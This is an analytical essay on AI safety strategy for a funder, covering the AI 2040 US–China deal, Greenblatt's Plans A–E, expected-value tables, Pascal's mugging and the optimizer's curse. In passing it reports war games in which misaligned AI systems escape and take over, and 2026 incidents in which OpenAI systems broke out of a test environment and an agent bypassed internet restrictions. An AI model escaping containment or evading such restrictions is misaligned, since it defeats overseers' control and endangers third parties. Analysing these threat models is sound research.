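He has several reasons for taking the deal seriously anyway. China is behind in computing power, so an enforced tie would suit it once its leaders realise they may not catch up. American officials who don't fear AI takeover may still fear a coup by whoever controls the most powerful systems, or a war started by a rival about to lose. Governments can also change course quickly. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, but then ordered a halt to Claude's deployment because it feared users could get round the model's safeguards.

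Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Quite often the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after a dangerous system had already escaped. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players risk nothing and the organisers choose the starting point. But it does suggest that reaching an agreement in time may be harder than finding the will to make one.

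### Five levels of political will

Before *AI 2040* appeared, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had sorted the possibilities by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow takeoff.
- Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years.
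- Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, and the main task is to create political will.

The AI Futures Project's own Plans B to D are slightly different. Its Plan B, for example, includes sabotaging Chinese AI development.

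Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Based on the probability and risk of each of the five plans, he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

Such a conclusion can follow from the marginal rule. Reducing the risk within a level lowers total risk in proportion to that level's probability, and moving probability up a level lowers it in proportion to the difference between the two levels' risks. In the table below, the risks under Plans A and E are Greenblatt's, while the other risks and all the probabilities are invented for illustration. The last two columns show the fall in total risk, in percentage points.

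| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Cut this level's risk by one point | Move one point of probability up a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.05 | – |
| B | 10% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | 20% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Weighted by the probability of each plan, the total risk is about 44 percent, and Plans C and D account for more than 27 points of it. Suppose a new safety method removes a tenth of the risk wherever people use it. It would lower the total by 2 points through Plan D but by only 0.035 points through Plan A. Hardly anyone would bother to use it under Plan E, so most of the possible 1.5-point reduction there would be lost.

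Greenblatt's figures put the risk under Plan A 68 percentage points below the risk under Plan E. Plan A is four steps up from Plan E, so each step lowers the risk by 17 points on average, whatever the risks under the plans in between. Shifting one percentage point of probability up an average step therefore lowers the total risk by 0.17 points. If Plan D has a probability of 40 percent, a safety project would achieve the same reduction by lowering the risk under that plan by 0.43 points.

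The table also shows that making Plan A more likely is worth more than improving it. Eliminating Plan A's 7 percent risk would lower the total by only 0.35 points, while each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by 0.43 points. Even if Plan A were 20 percent likely, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, eliminating its risk would lower the total by 1.4 points, only about as much as moving three points of probability from D to A.

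A safety researcher inside an AI company can probably lower the risk under Plans C and D more easily than she can bring about a treaty, while the opposite may be true for a former diplomat. Greenblatt's views fit this division of labor. In a July 2026 comment that thezvi quotes, he called Plan A unlikely but thought pushing for something like it was worthwhile.

### What a recommendation can change

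Working out a recommendation in detail shows which steps could fail. Kokotajlo noticed, for example, that chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides want. If China has lost track of the smuggled chips on its own territory, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. So he wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. A forecaster who expects no deal has little reason to look for this problem.

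Listing the steps also shows how many things have to go right. The forum post *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025 and says the plan would fail if any one of them were false. If the conditions were independent and each 90 percent likely, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent. Adding backup routes helps more than slightly improving a step that is already likely to work.

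People can also start work on parts of a plan before anyone adopts it. Plan A needs devices that show what a data centre is doing, and equipment that lets existing data centres serve customers but prevents them from training new models. Kokotajlo estimates that the first generation would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Without this equipment, inspectors could still check that the chips were switched off, but the owners would lose all the income from them.

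Preparing for a plan can make it more likely to happen. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready determines what follows. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an AI crisis that makes both governments willing to negotiate. If they would then reach a deal 10 percent of the time without a prepared plan and 25 percent of the time with one, preparation raises the probability of a deal from 4 to 10 percent. A forecast of 4 percent is therefore correct only if nobody prepares. Given the risks in the table, moving six percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers total risk by 2.6 points.

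Expectations can have the same effect. Suppose each government gains 3 units if both prepare for a deal and loses 1 if it prepares alone. If a government thinks the other will prepare with probability p, preparing is worth 3p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.25. If both governments put p at 0.2, neither prepares and there is no deal. If a credible public plan raises both estimates to 0.3, both prepare, so the pessimistic and the more hopeful forecasts are both self-fulfilling.

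This can also do harm. Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A before publication, objects to its emphasis on a race with China. Kokotajlo partly agrees, saying the scenario concedes too much by assuming that neither country will regulate unless the other does. If officials read often enough that a rival is bound to race, they may race too. A moderate proposal can also make a more cautious one look extreme, even if the people proposing it would have preferred the cautious one.

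Most people know a published plan only from a sentence or two. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up *AI 2040* as a prescription to "slow everything down". That summary leaves out the plan's yearly doubling of the economy and its publication of research. People who coordinate around a summary like this may promote something quite different from the plan.

### Is the plan wishful thinking?

The most common objection is that neither government would agree. One reader of the announcement argues that American politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a government alarmed enough to make this deal would probably take over the AI companies first. Another critic doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, as the scenario requires, especially if the purpose is to make them easy for the United States to destroy.

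Kokotajlo replies that the group never predicted a deal. That answers the charge of bad forecasting, but the funder still needs a probability. The 5 to 20 percent estimate comes from people who want the plan to happen and have spent a year imagining how it could. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. This is less of a problem here because the estimate covers "something like" Plan A, so many different deals would count. Even so, the funder would do well to ask for estimates from forecasters who had no part in writing the plan.

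Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, says he first dismissed the plan because too many unlikely things had to go right, then realised this might reflect how hard the problem is. Both reactions are reasonable. A one in ten chance of success is no reason to reject a plan if the alternatives are much worse, but the difficulty of a problem doesn't make any particular solution more likely to work.

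The objection is stronger if superintelligence is far away. thezvi, who expects it soon, accepts that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, because the plan would impose heavy restrictions to prevent a danger that isn't imminent.

Another objection is that planning for a treaty neglects the possibility that there won't be one. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by recommending Plan A while preparing for Plan C, which is likelier. In a discussion of the scenario, one of the project's authors explains that its roadmap for alignment research assumes the much shorter time available under Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C as a situation in which a responsible company is in the lead and is willing to give up a lot to slow down for several months.

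Some policies help at several levels. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, which would reduce the share for research and training from perhaps half today to 20 percent. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and he expects China to gain only a little ground because many of its advances follow American ones. The rule needs no treaty, would give safety teams more time under Plans C and D, and would show China that the United States will make real sacrifices.

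Suppose such a rule lowers takeover risk by 2 percentage points under Plans C and D and moves half a percentage point of probability from D to A. With the figures in the table, it lowers total risk by 0.65 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 1.5 points. Of that, 1.3 points come from the worlds without a treaty, so a funder who backed the rule only as a step towards Plan A would be ignoring most of its value.

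### When half a plan is worse than none

A plan that would be the best available if governments carried out all of it can do harm if they carry out only part. Tom Davidson describes this worry in the most detail in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal in Plan A limits progress in software but allows computing power to grow by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal broke down in 2033, the burst would be 25 times faster than without the deal. By 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could take a day.

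How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose takeover risk is 5 percent if the deal holds and 90 percent if it breaks down. With a breakdown probability b, the deal lowers the risk from its original level r only if

0.05 × (1 − b) + 0.90 × b < r, which gives b < (r − 0.05) / 0.85

Someone who puts r at 50 percent should accept the deal if the chance of breakdown is below 53 percent, but at 10 percent that threshold falls to 6 percent. If r is 99 percent, even a deal that is certain to collapse is an improvement. So the people most worried about AI have the least reason to fear a fragile deal, which may partly explain why they find Plan A easier to accept.

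Plan A's safeguard against cheating is the threat to destroy the cheater's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending a signal. Forethought doubts that this would work because inspectors might take days to detect cheating, and by then a secret project could have finished. The cheater might also defend its data centres or copy its most important software elsewhere.

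Davidson is most worried that if one country broke the deal, the other would decide not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. To prevent a quick recovery, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal.

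The war games include examples of partial adoption. In about ten games, the players started with a provisional agreement to try Plan A, and the results were much better on average. But in about two games, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent, and they learned little about alignment for several years. Then a new American government lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over.

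Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks Plan A is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and very strong transparency would accomplish a lot on their own. Kokotajlo adds that if a deal broke down, the world would probably be no worse off than without one, since scientists would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. But this assumes the countries would actually destroy the extra computing power.

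These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the plan. Monitoring chips and publishing safety research would probably help even if a treaty never followed. Letting computing power grow a hundredfold while relying on a limit that a future president could lift is dangerous unless the threat to destroy the added hardware is credible. A funder can therefore support monitoring now and oppose the build-up until the means of reversing it have passed realistic tests.

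Forethought suggests a different order, in which countries could stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. They could add computing power later if that proved unsafe, whereas a country that has already built an enormous stock of computing power will be reluctant to destroy it. However, software spreads to secret projects more easily than hardware, and systems built this way may be harder to oversee. Davidson only leans towards this alternative and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

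### Events since July 2026

Within days of *AI 2040*'s publication, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo said this was worse misbehaviour than he had expected by 2026. Such incidents make a deal somewhat more likely if they frighten governments, but they also show that companies may lose control before any government acts.

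In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay, but it is stronger evidence for Plan C than for Plan A, because one company can pause without an agreement with its competitors, let alone with China.

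The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Public support from company leaders makes it harder to dismiss a slowdown as a fringe idea, but neither promise limits the pace of development.

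In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. This could give the government some experience of oversight, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and it might reduce the pressure for binding rules. Trump promised on the day of the signing not to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

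The most direct evidence is that the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Any deal would need regular contact of this kind. But the two governments have agreed only to talk, and countries often talk for years without limiting anything.

Suppose the funder gave a deal like Plan A a 10 percent chance in July, and thinks the dialogue was 1.5 times as likely to begin if a deal is coming as if one isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the probability to about 14 percent. She shouldn't adjust by the same factor again for each of the other events, because most of them followed from the same alarm about the same incidents. Even at 14 percent, eliminating the whole 7 percent takeover risk under Plan A would lower total risk by only one percentage point. The dialogue gives her more reason to pay for monitoring equipment that negotiators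 could use than to refine what happens after they succeed.

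## What if a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous value?

The least likely future in the funder's original table had a probability of one in ten. Other futures are almost impossible, but so good that they could outweigh everything in that table. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria. The donor can instead pay for research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could run happy minds forever.

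Suppose the funder gives a finite version of this future a probability of one in ten billion and a value of 10¹³, on the scale where the treaty has a value of 90. The product is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1,000, whereas her other three futures contribute a total of 27. If one unit of effort raised the probability to two in ten billion, she would gain another 1,000 points, over 800 times what she gains from the first unit spent on improving the race. Rescaling the values so that the new future has a value of 100 doesn't help, because the treaty's value falls to less than a billionth of a point and the ratios stay the same.

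### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

*Fanaticism* is the view that a large enough value can make up for any probability above zero, however small. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that an ε chance of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is larger than v/ε.

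A dishonest person could exploit this. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) gives a version of Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the victim gives his story a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the expected value of paying him is 1,000 happy days. If she thinks it a million times less likely, he can promise a million times as many days. The name refers to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which relied on an infinite reward, but the mugger needs to promise only a finite one. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who appeals to research on existential risk instead of magic.

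One reply, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, is to lower the probability of any claim that one person is in a position to affect vastly many others. If one person decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. So before she looks at any evidence, the victim should put her chance of being that person at about 1/N. The expected number of people she affects is then N × 1/N = 1, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

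The penalty works against empty promises, but it has odd results when the mugger offers evidence. Suppose he claims to control the fate of 10⁵⁰ people and performs a miracle that is a trillion times more likely if he is honest. His claim still has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁸, so the victim should remain almost certain that he is lying, yet the expected number of people at stake is now a trillion. The penalty also depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't cover Kosonen's stranger, who offers all the happy days to one person. To cover that case, a defender would have to base the penalty on days of life instead.

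### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing such gambles is harder than it looks. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

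| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

The 1,001st trade lowers the probability from 0.3677 to 0.3673 and makes the prize ten times as large, so the expected number of years rises by a factor of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Refusing it seems absurdly cautious, but someone who accepts all 50,000 trades has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

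Any theory about such choices must therefore have one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory allows the whole chain, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A *timid* theory rejects some trade in the chain, however much the devil increases the prize. An *intransitive* theory allows every trade but still ranks the last ticket below the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour intransitivity. In practice, the devil could charge a small fee for exchanging the last ticket for the first, then start the chain again.

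### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and thinks our intuitions against it deserve little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

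He also argues that the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone thinks no prize with probability ε, however large, can beat a certain value of 100. If she would still give up a certain value of 1 for a large enough prize with probability ε, then multiplying every value by 100 reverses her choice, even though the gambles' structure is unchanged. If she wouldn't give up any certain gain, however small, for a prize with probability ε, then there must be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

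His most surprising argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age. Nobody's choice today can affect how good life was there, but the total value of the world includes it. Suppose a person prefers a sure gain to a long shot, and is so uncertain about life in the Indus Valley that she gives extreme values a substantial probability. For some patterns of uncertainty, adding this unknown value to both options gives the long shot at least as high a chance as the sure gain of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. The principle of *stochastic dominance* then requires her to prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life there was, she would no longer prefer it, whatever they found.

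Kosonen's thesis weakens this argument. She derives fanaticism from three principles: stochastic dominance, *background independence* (adding the same known value to every outcome doesn't change which option is better) and *negative reflection* (people shouldn't prefer an option if they know they wouldn't prefer it after learning more). But she also uses stochastic dominance and negative reflection alone to derive that fanaticism is false. So the three principles can't all be true without restriction, even though each one looks sensible.

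A more familiar defence is that maximising expected value works best in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not for long enough to win a gamble with tiny odds. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral choices, so someone will win even gambles with tiny odds. That reply doesn't work for every gamble. Kosonen imagines Satan offering a coin toss every fifty years for a billion years. If the coin ever lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets, but each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers for fifty years. The coin is so unlikely to land heads that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). A large enough prize gives every toss a positive expected value, but if people keep accepting, they will almost certainly suffer for the whole billion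 years.

Accepting fanaticism also makes infinite rewards all-important. If a tiny chance of a huge finite reward beats any sure gain, the same chance of an infinite reward does too. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that a fanatic should in practice spend all her effort pursuing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. This makes fanaticism a poor argument for AI safety in particular. A funder who supports alignment research because the stakes are astronomical would have to drop it as soon as another project offered a slightly better chance of an infinite reward.

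### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton's own solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton leaves the threshold to each person's judgement, within reason.

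In its simple form, the rule of ignoring very improbable outcomes fails badly. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars, drawn at random from −1 up to some enormous number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each possible payout is so improbable that the rule ignores all of them.

Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that the rule also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover this century is 20 percent, spread evenly over its 36,525 days. The chance of a takeover on any particular day is about 1 in 183,000, below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Someone who applied the rule to each day separately would ignore the whole 20 percent.

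*Tail discounting* avoids this problem. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends of the list, each with a total probability equal to the threshold. How finely she divides the outcomes no longer matters. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argues that this wouldn't lead anyone to ignore human extinction, because extinction ranks between better futures and worse ones, such as a world full of suffering, and both are likely enough to count.

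But the threshold still produces a sudden jump. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under the rule, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

### Putting a ceiling on value

A funder could instead decide that value, or at least the utility she uses in her calculations, can never exceed some limit. For example, she could replace each value V with

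u(V) = 1,000V / (V + 1,000)

which stays close to V for small values and never reaches 1,000. The treaty's 90 becomes 82.6, and the positronium future's 10¹³ becomes almost exactly 1,000. Multiplied by one in ten billion, the latter contributes a ten-millionth of a point, and no larger promise can raise it noticeably.

The ceiling causes problems even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first bet is better.

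A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes today's choices depend on distant events. If many happy civilisations existed in other galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be near the ceiling, in which case ending poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Kosonen shows that someone who combines a ceiling with the view that the world's value is the sum of people's well-being will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

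There is also no obvious place to put the ceiling. A low ceiling, near the value of MacAskill's common-sense utopia, strengthens the case for prioritizing survival over flourishing. With a very high ceiling, a mugger who promises enough can still get the funder's money.

### Weighting outcomes by risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps utility as it is and changes how the probabilities count. In her theory, each person has a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

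REU = Σ [r(P(x or better)) − r(P(better than x))] × u(x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. If r(p) = p, the expression in brackets is just the probability of x, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

In the funder's original table, the chance of patchy regulation or better is 0.4 and the chance of a treaty is 0.1. With r(p) = p², the total is

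(1 − 0.16) × 10 + (0.16 − 0.01) × 40 + 0.01 × 90 = 15.3

compared with 27 before. Her priorities change too. Raising the value of the race from 10 to 12 now gains 1.68 instead of 1.2, and moving one percentage point of probability from the race to the treaty gains only 0.35 instead of 0.8. A cautious funder therefore has more reason to make the worst future less bad.

But caution of this kind doesn't stop the mugger. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ now has a weight of 10⁻²⁰, so the positronium future contributes a ten-millionth of a point. If its value rises from 10¹³ to 10²³, it contributes 1,000 points again. Only a function that gives small probabilities no weight would prevent this, and that brings back the problems of a threshold.

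There is also a case against risk weighting in everyday decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a long series of choices together, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time.

Perhaps no rule can do everything that opponents of fanaticism want. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) proves that fully satisfying their intuitions conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in circles, making outcomes better should not make an option worse, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. A funder should be suspicious of any project whose case depends on a tiny probability of astronomical value, because no rule handles such cases well. She should also check whether her own projects are of this kind.

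### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of averting it

Critics sometimes call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and defenders often reply that the probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is far from tiny. The LessWrong post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, April 2026) argues that this reply overlooks the chance that a given action will change the outcome. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is tiny.

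The probability of catastrophe does matter indirectly, because a higher risk leaves more to remove. According to a forum *Summary* of Kosonen's 2023 paper, she makes the deliberately cautious assumption that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. A donation of $10,000 then lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If the risk is 20 percent and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, a grant of $500,000 lowers it by one in a million:

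0.20 × 0.01 × (500,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 0.000001

About 8 billion people are alive today, so the grant's one-in-a-million chance of saving them all amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $62.50. Kosonen estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives for $10,000, or one for every $4,000. This case for the grant doesn't depend on an astronomically valuable future, but it does rest on the assumption about what $1 billion achieves, which nobody has measured. If the money were a hundred times less effective than assumed, the malaria charity would save more of the people now alive per dollar.

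By Kosonen's own cautious estimates, $10,000 of AI safety work saves only 0.8 of a life among people now living, so it outperforms the malaria charity only if future people are counted. She calculates that humanity would have to last just another 265 years for it to do so. Even in Thorstad's model, a constant risk of 20 percent per century leaves an expected future worth four centuries.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that acting on it isn't Pascal's mugging, because most readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because if each person in the chain had a 1 percent chance of passing the message on effectively, the whole chain would work one time in a hundred million. That is still vastly more likely than a stranger having magical powers.

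Some replies to the post defended the argument Thornley criticises. One commenter said that people usually apply it to what governments should do, and that if the risk is high, a government can probably reduce it a good deal. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly heard it used to reassure individuals who were deciding whether to work on AI safety.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, another commenter pointed out that safety work can also cause a catastrophe, and Thornley accepted this too. Suppose a grant is estimated to have a three in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one. Its net benefit is then a one in a million reduction in risk. But if the estimated chance of averting a catastrophe is 50% too high, the true chance is two in a million and the grant has no net benefit.

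### Do many small contributions escape the problem?

Large groups often depend on actions that almost never matter individually. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of pilots, who train for engine failures that cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Nobody thinks these pilots have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so an industry that ignored every risk of that size would lose several aircraft annually.

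Kosonen makes a similar point about an asteroid on course for Earth. Suppose people can launch 100,000 cheap interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting it. Together they have a 99 percent chance of success. But someone who follows Buffon's threshold and considers each launch separately will launch none. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should ask whether the whole group has a substantial chance of making a difference.

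One reader of the *Summary* objected that a donor controls only her own donation, so it is unclear why the group's chance should matter to her. It doesn't have to matter if she maximises expected value. Her grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and she needs to know about other donors only to estimate its effect. A donor who ignores small probabilities does need a reason to consider the group's chance. She might think people should follow rules that would work well if everyone followed them, or she might treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. Without such a reason, she has to accept that a world of people like her would let the asteroid hit.

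But joining a group helps only if the contributions add up. Ten thousand grants that each lower the risk by one in a million would together lower it by one percentage point, as long as returns don't diminish. Ten thousand people who pay the same mugger still have a combined chance of success of only 10⁻¹⁵, because if he is lying to one of them, he is lying to all of them. Similarly, donors to positronium research can never raise their chance of success above the probability that the universe has the right structure.

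AI safety has some of this shared uncertainty, because if alignment is impossible, all the research on it fails together. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nothing anyone does will affect the outcome. The remaining 30 percent chance that the field's work matters is far above any threshold Buffon or Condorcet proposed, so she can treat a grant to the field as an ordinary small contribution to a large effort. She should be much more doubtful about a project that would work only if several unlikely theories were all true, even if a thousand other donors supported it.

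## What if the estimates are too weak to multiply?

The comparison between AI safety and malaria nets depended on a guess about what $1 billion of safety work achieves. A funder who compares many projects has to make many such guesses, and the errors don't cancel out if she picks the project with the highest estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose her estimates are right on average, with some too high and some too low. The project at the top of her list probably got there partly because its estimate was too high, so it will usually be worth less than she expects. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three projects are each worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who trusts it expects 0.85 from a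 project worth nothing. With thirty worthless projects, the average gap rises to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens only slowly as the real differences between projects grow. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that led the original paper to understate the curse. If the projects' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the chooser picks the best project 73 percent of the time.

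Picking the project with the highest estimate can still be the right decision. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says the mistake is believing the estimate afterwards. A society that sets its safety budget by taking the estimate for its best-looking project at face value will spend too much.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated thirty charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 lives for the other half, which were the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. An evaluator who ignored the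 speculative charities and chose the one with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate V with a *prior* m, the value the funder would have expected before anyone studied the project:

adjusted estimate = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 / (1 + (σₑ/σₜ)²)

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors, and σₜ is the standard deviation of the projects' true values. Larger errors move the adjusted estimate closer to the prior.

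Suppose an adviser tells the funder that a unit of campaigning would raise the treaty's probability by 2.5 percentage points. The treaty is worth 80 points more than the race, so the expected gain is 2.0 points, well above the 1.2 she expects from improving the race. But she has good evidence about the race and very little about the campaign. Suppose also that she expects a gain of 0.5 from a typical project, and that the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 0.5.

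| | Improve the race | Campaign for the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted estimate | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The campaign loses its lead. To regain it, the adviser's figure would have to be above about 4.1 percentage points per unit.

With α at 0.2, though, the prior gets four fifths of the weight. If the funder thought a typical campaign gained 1.5 instead of 0.5, the adjusted estimate would be 1.6 and the campaign would win easily. So the correction reduces the effect of a bad estimate, but the result still depends heavily on her opinion of campaigns in general.

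She can't observe σₑ or σₜ either. The discount depends on their ratio, so a field with errors four times as large deserves no extra discount if its true values are also four times as spread out. Supporters of AI safety can reasonably claim that this describes their field, where most projects may achieve nothing and a few may matter enormously. But they can't show it, because nobody has a record of predicted and actual results.

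As titotal notes, the curse is weaker when several projects share the same errors. If every estimate in AI safety depends on the same mistaken arrival date, the mistake may not change how the projects rank, but it would still distort a comparison with malaria nets. There is also a risk of correcting an estimate twice. GiveWell already multiplies the measured effect of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, so a further discount would partly count the same doubt again.

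### Ellsberg's urn

To shrink an estimate, the funder has to know roughly how wrong it might be, and she may not know even that. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty that a person cannot express as a single probability. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic illustration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and the second implies that yellow does too, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

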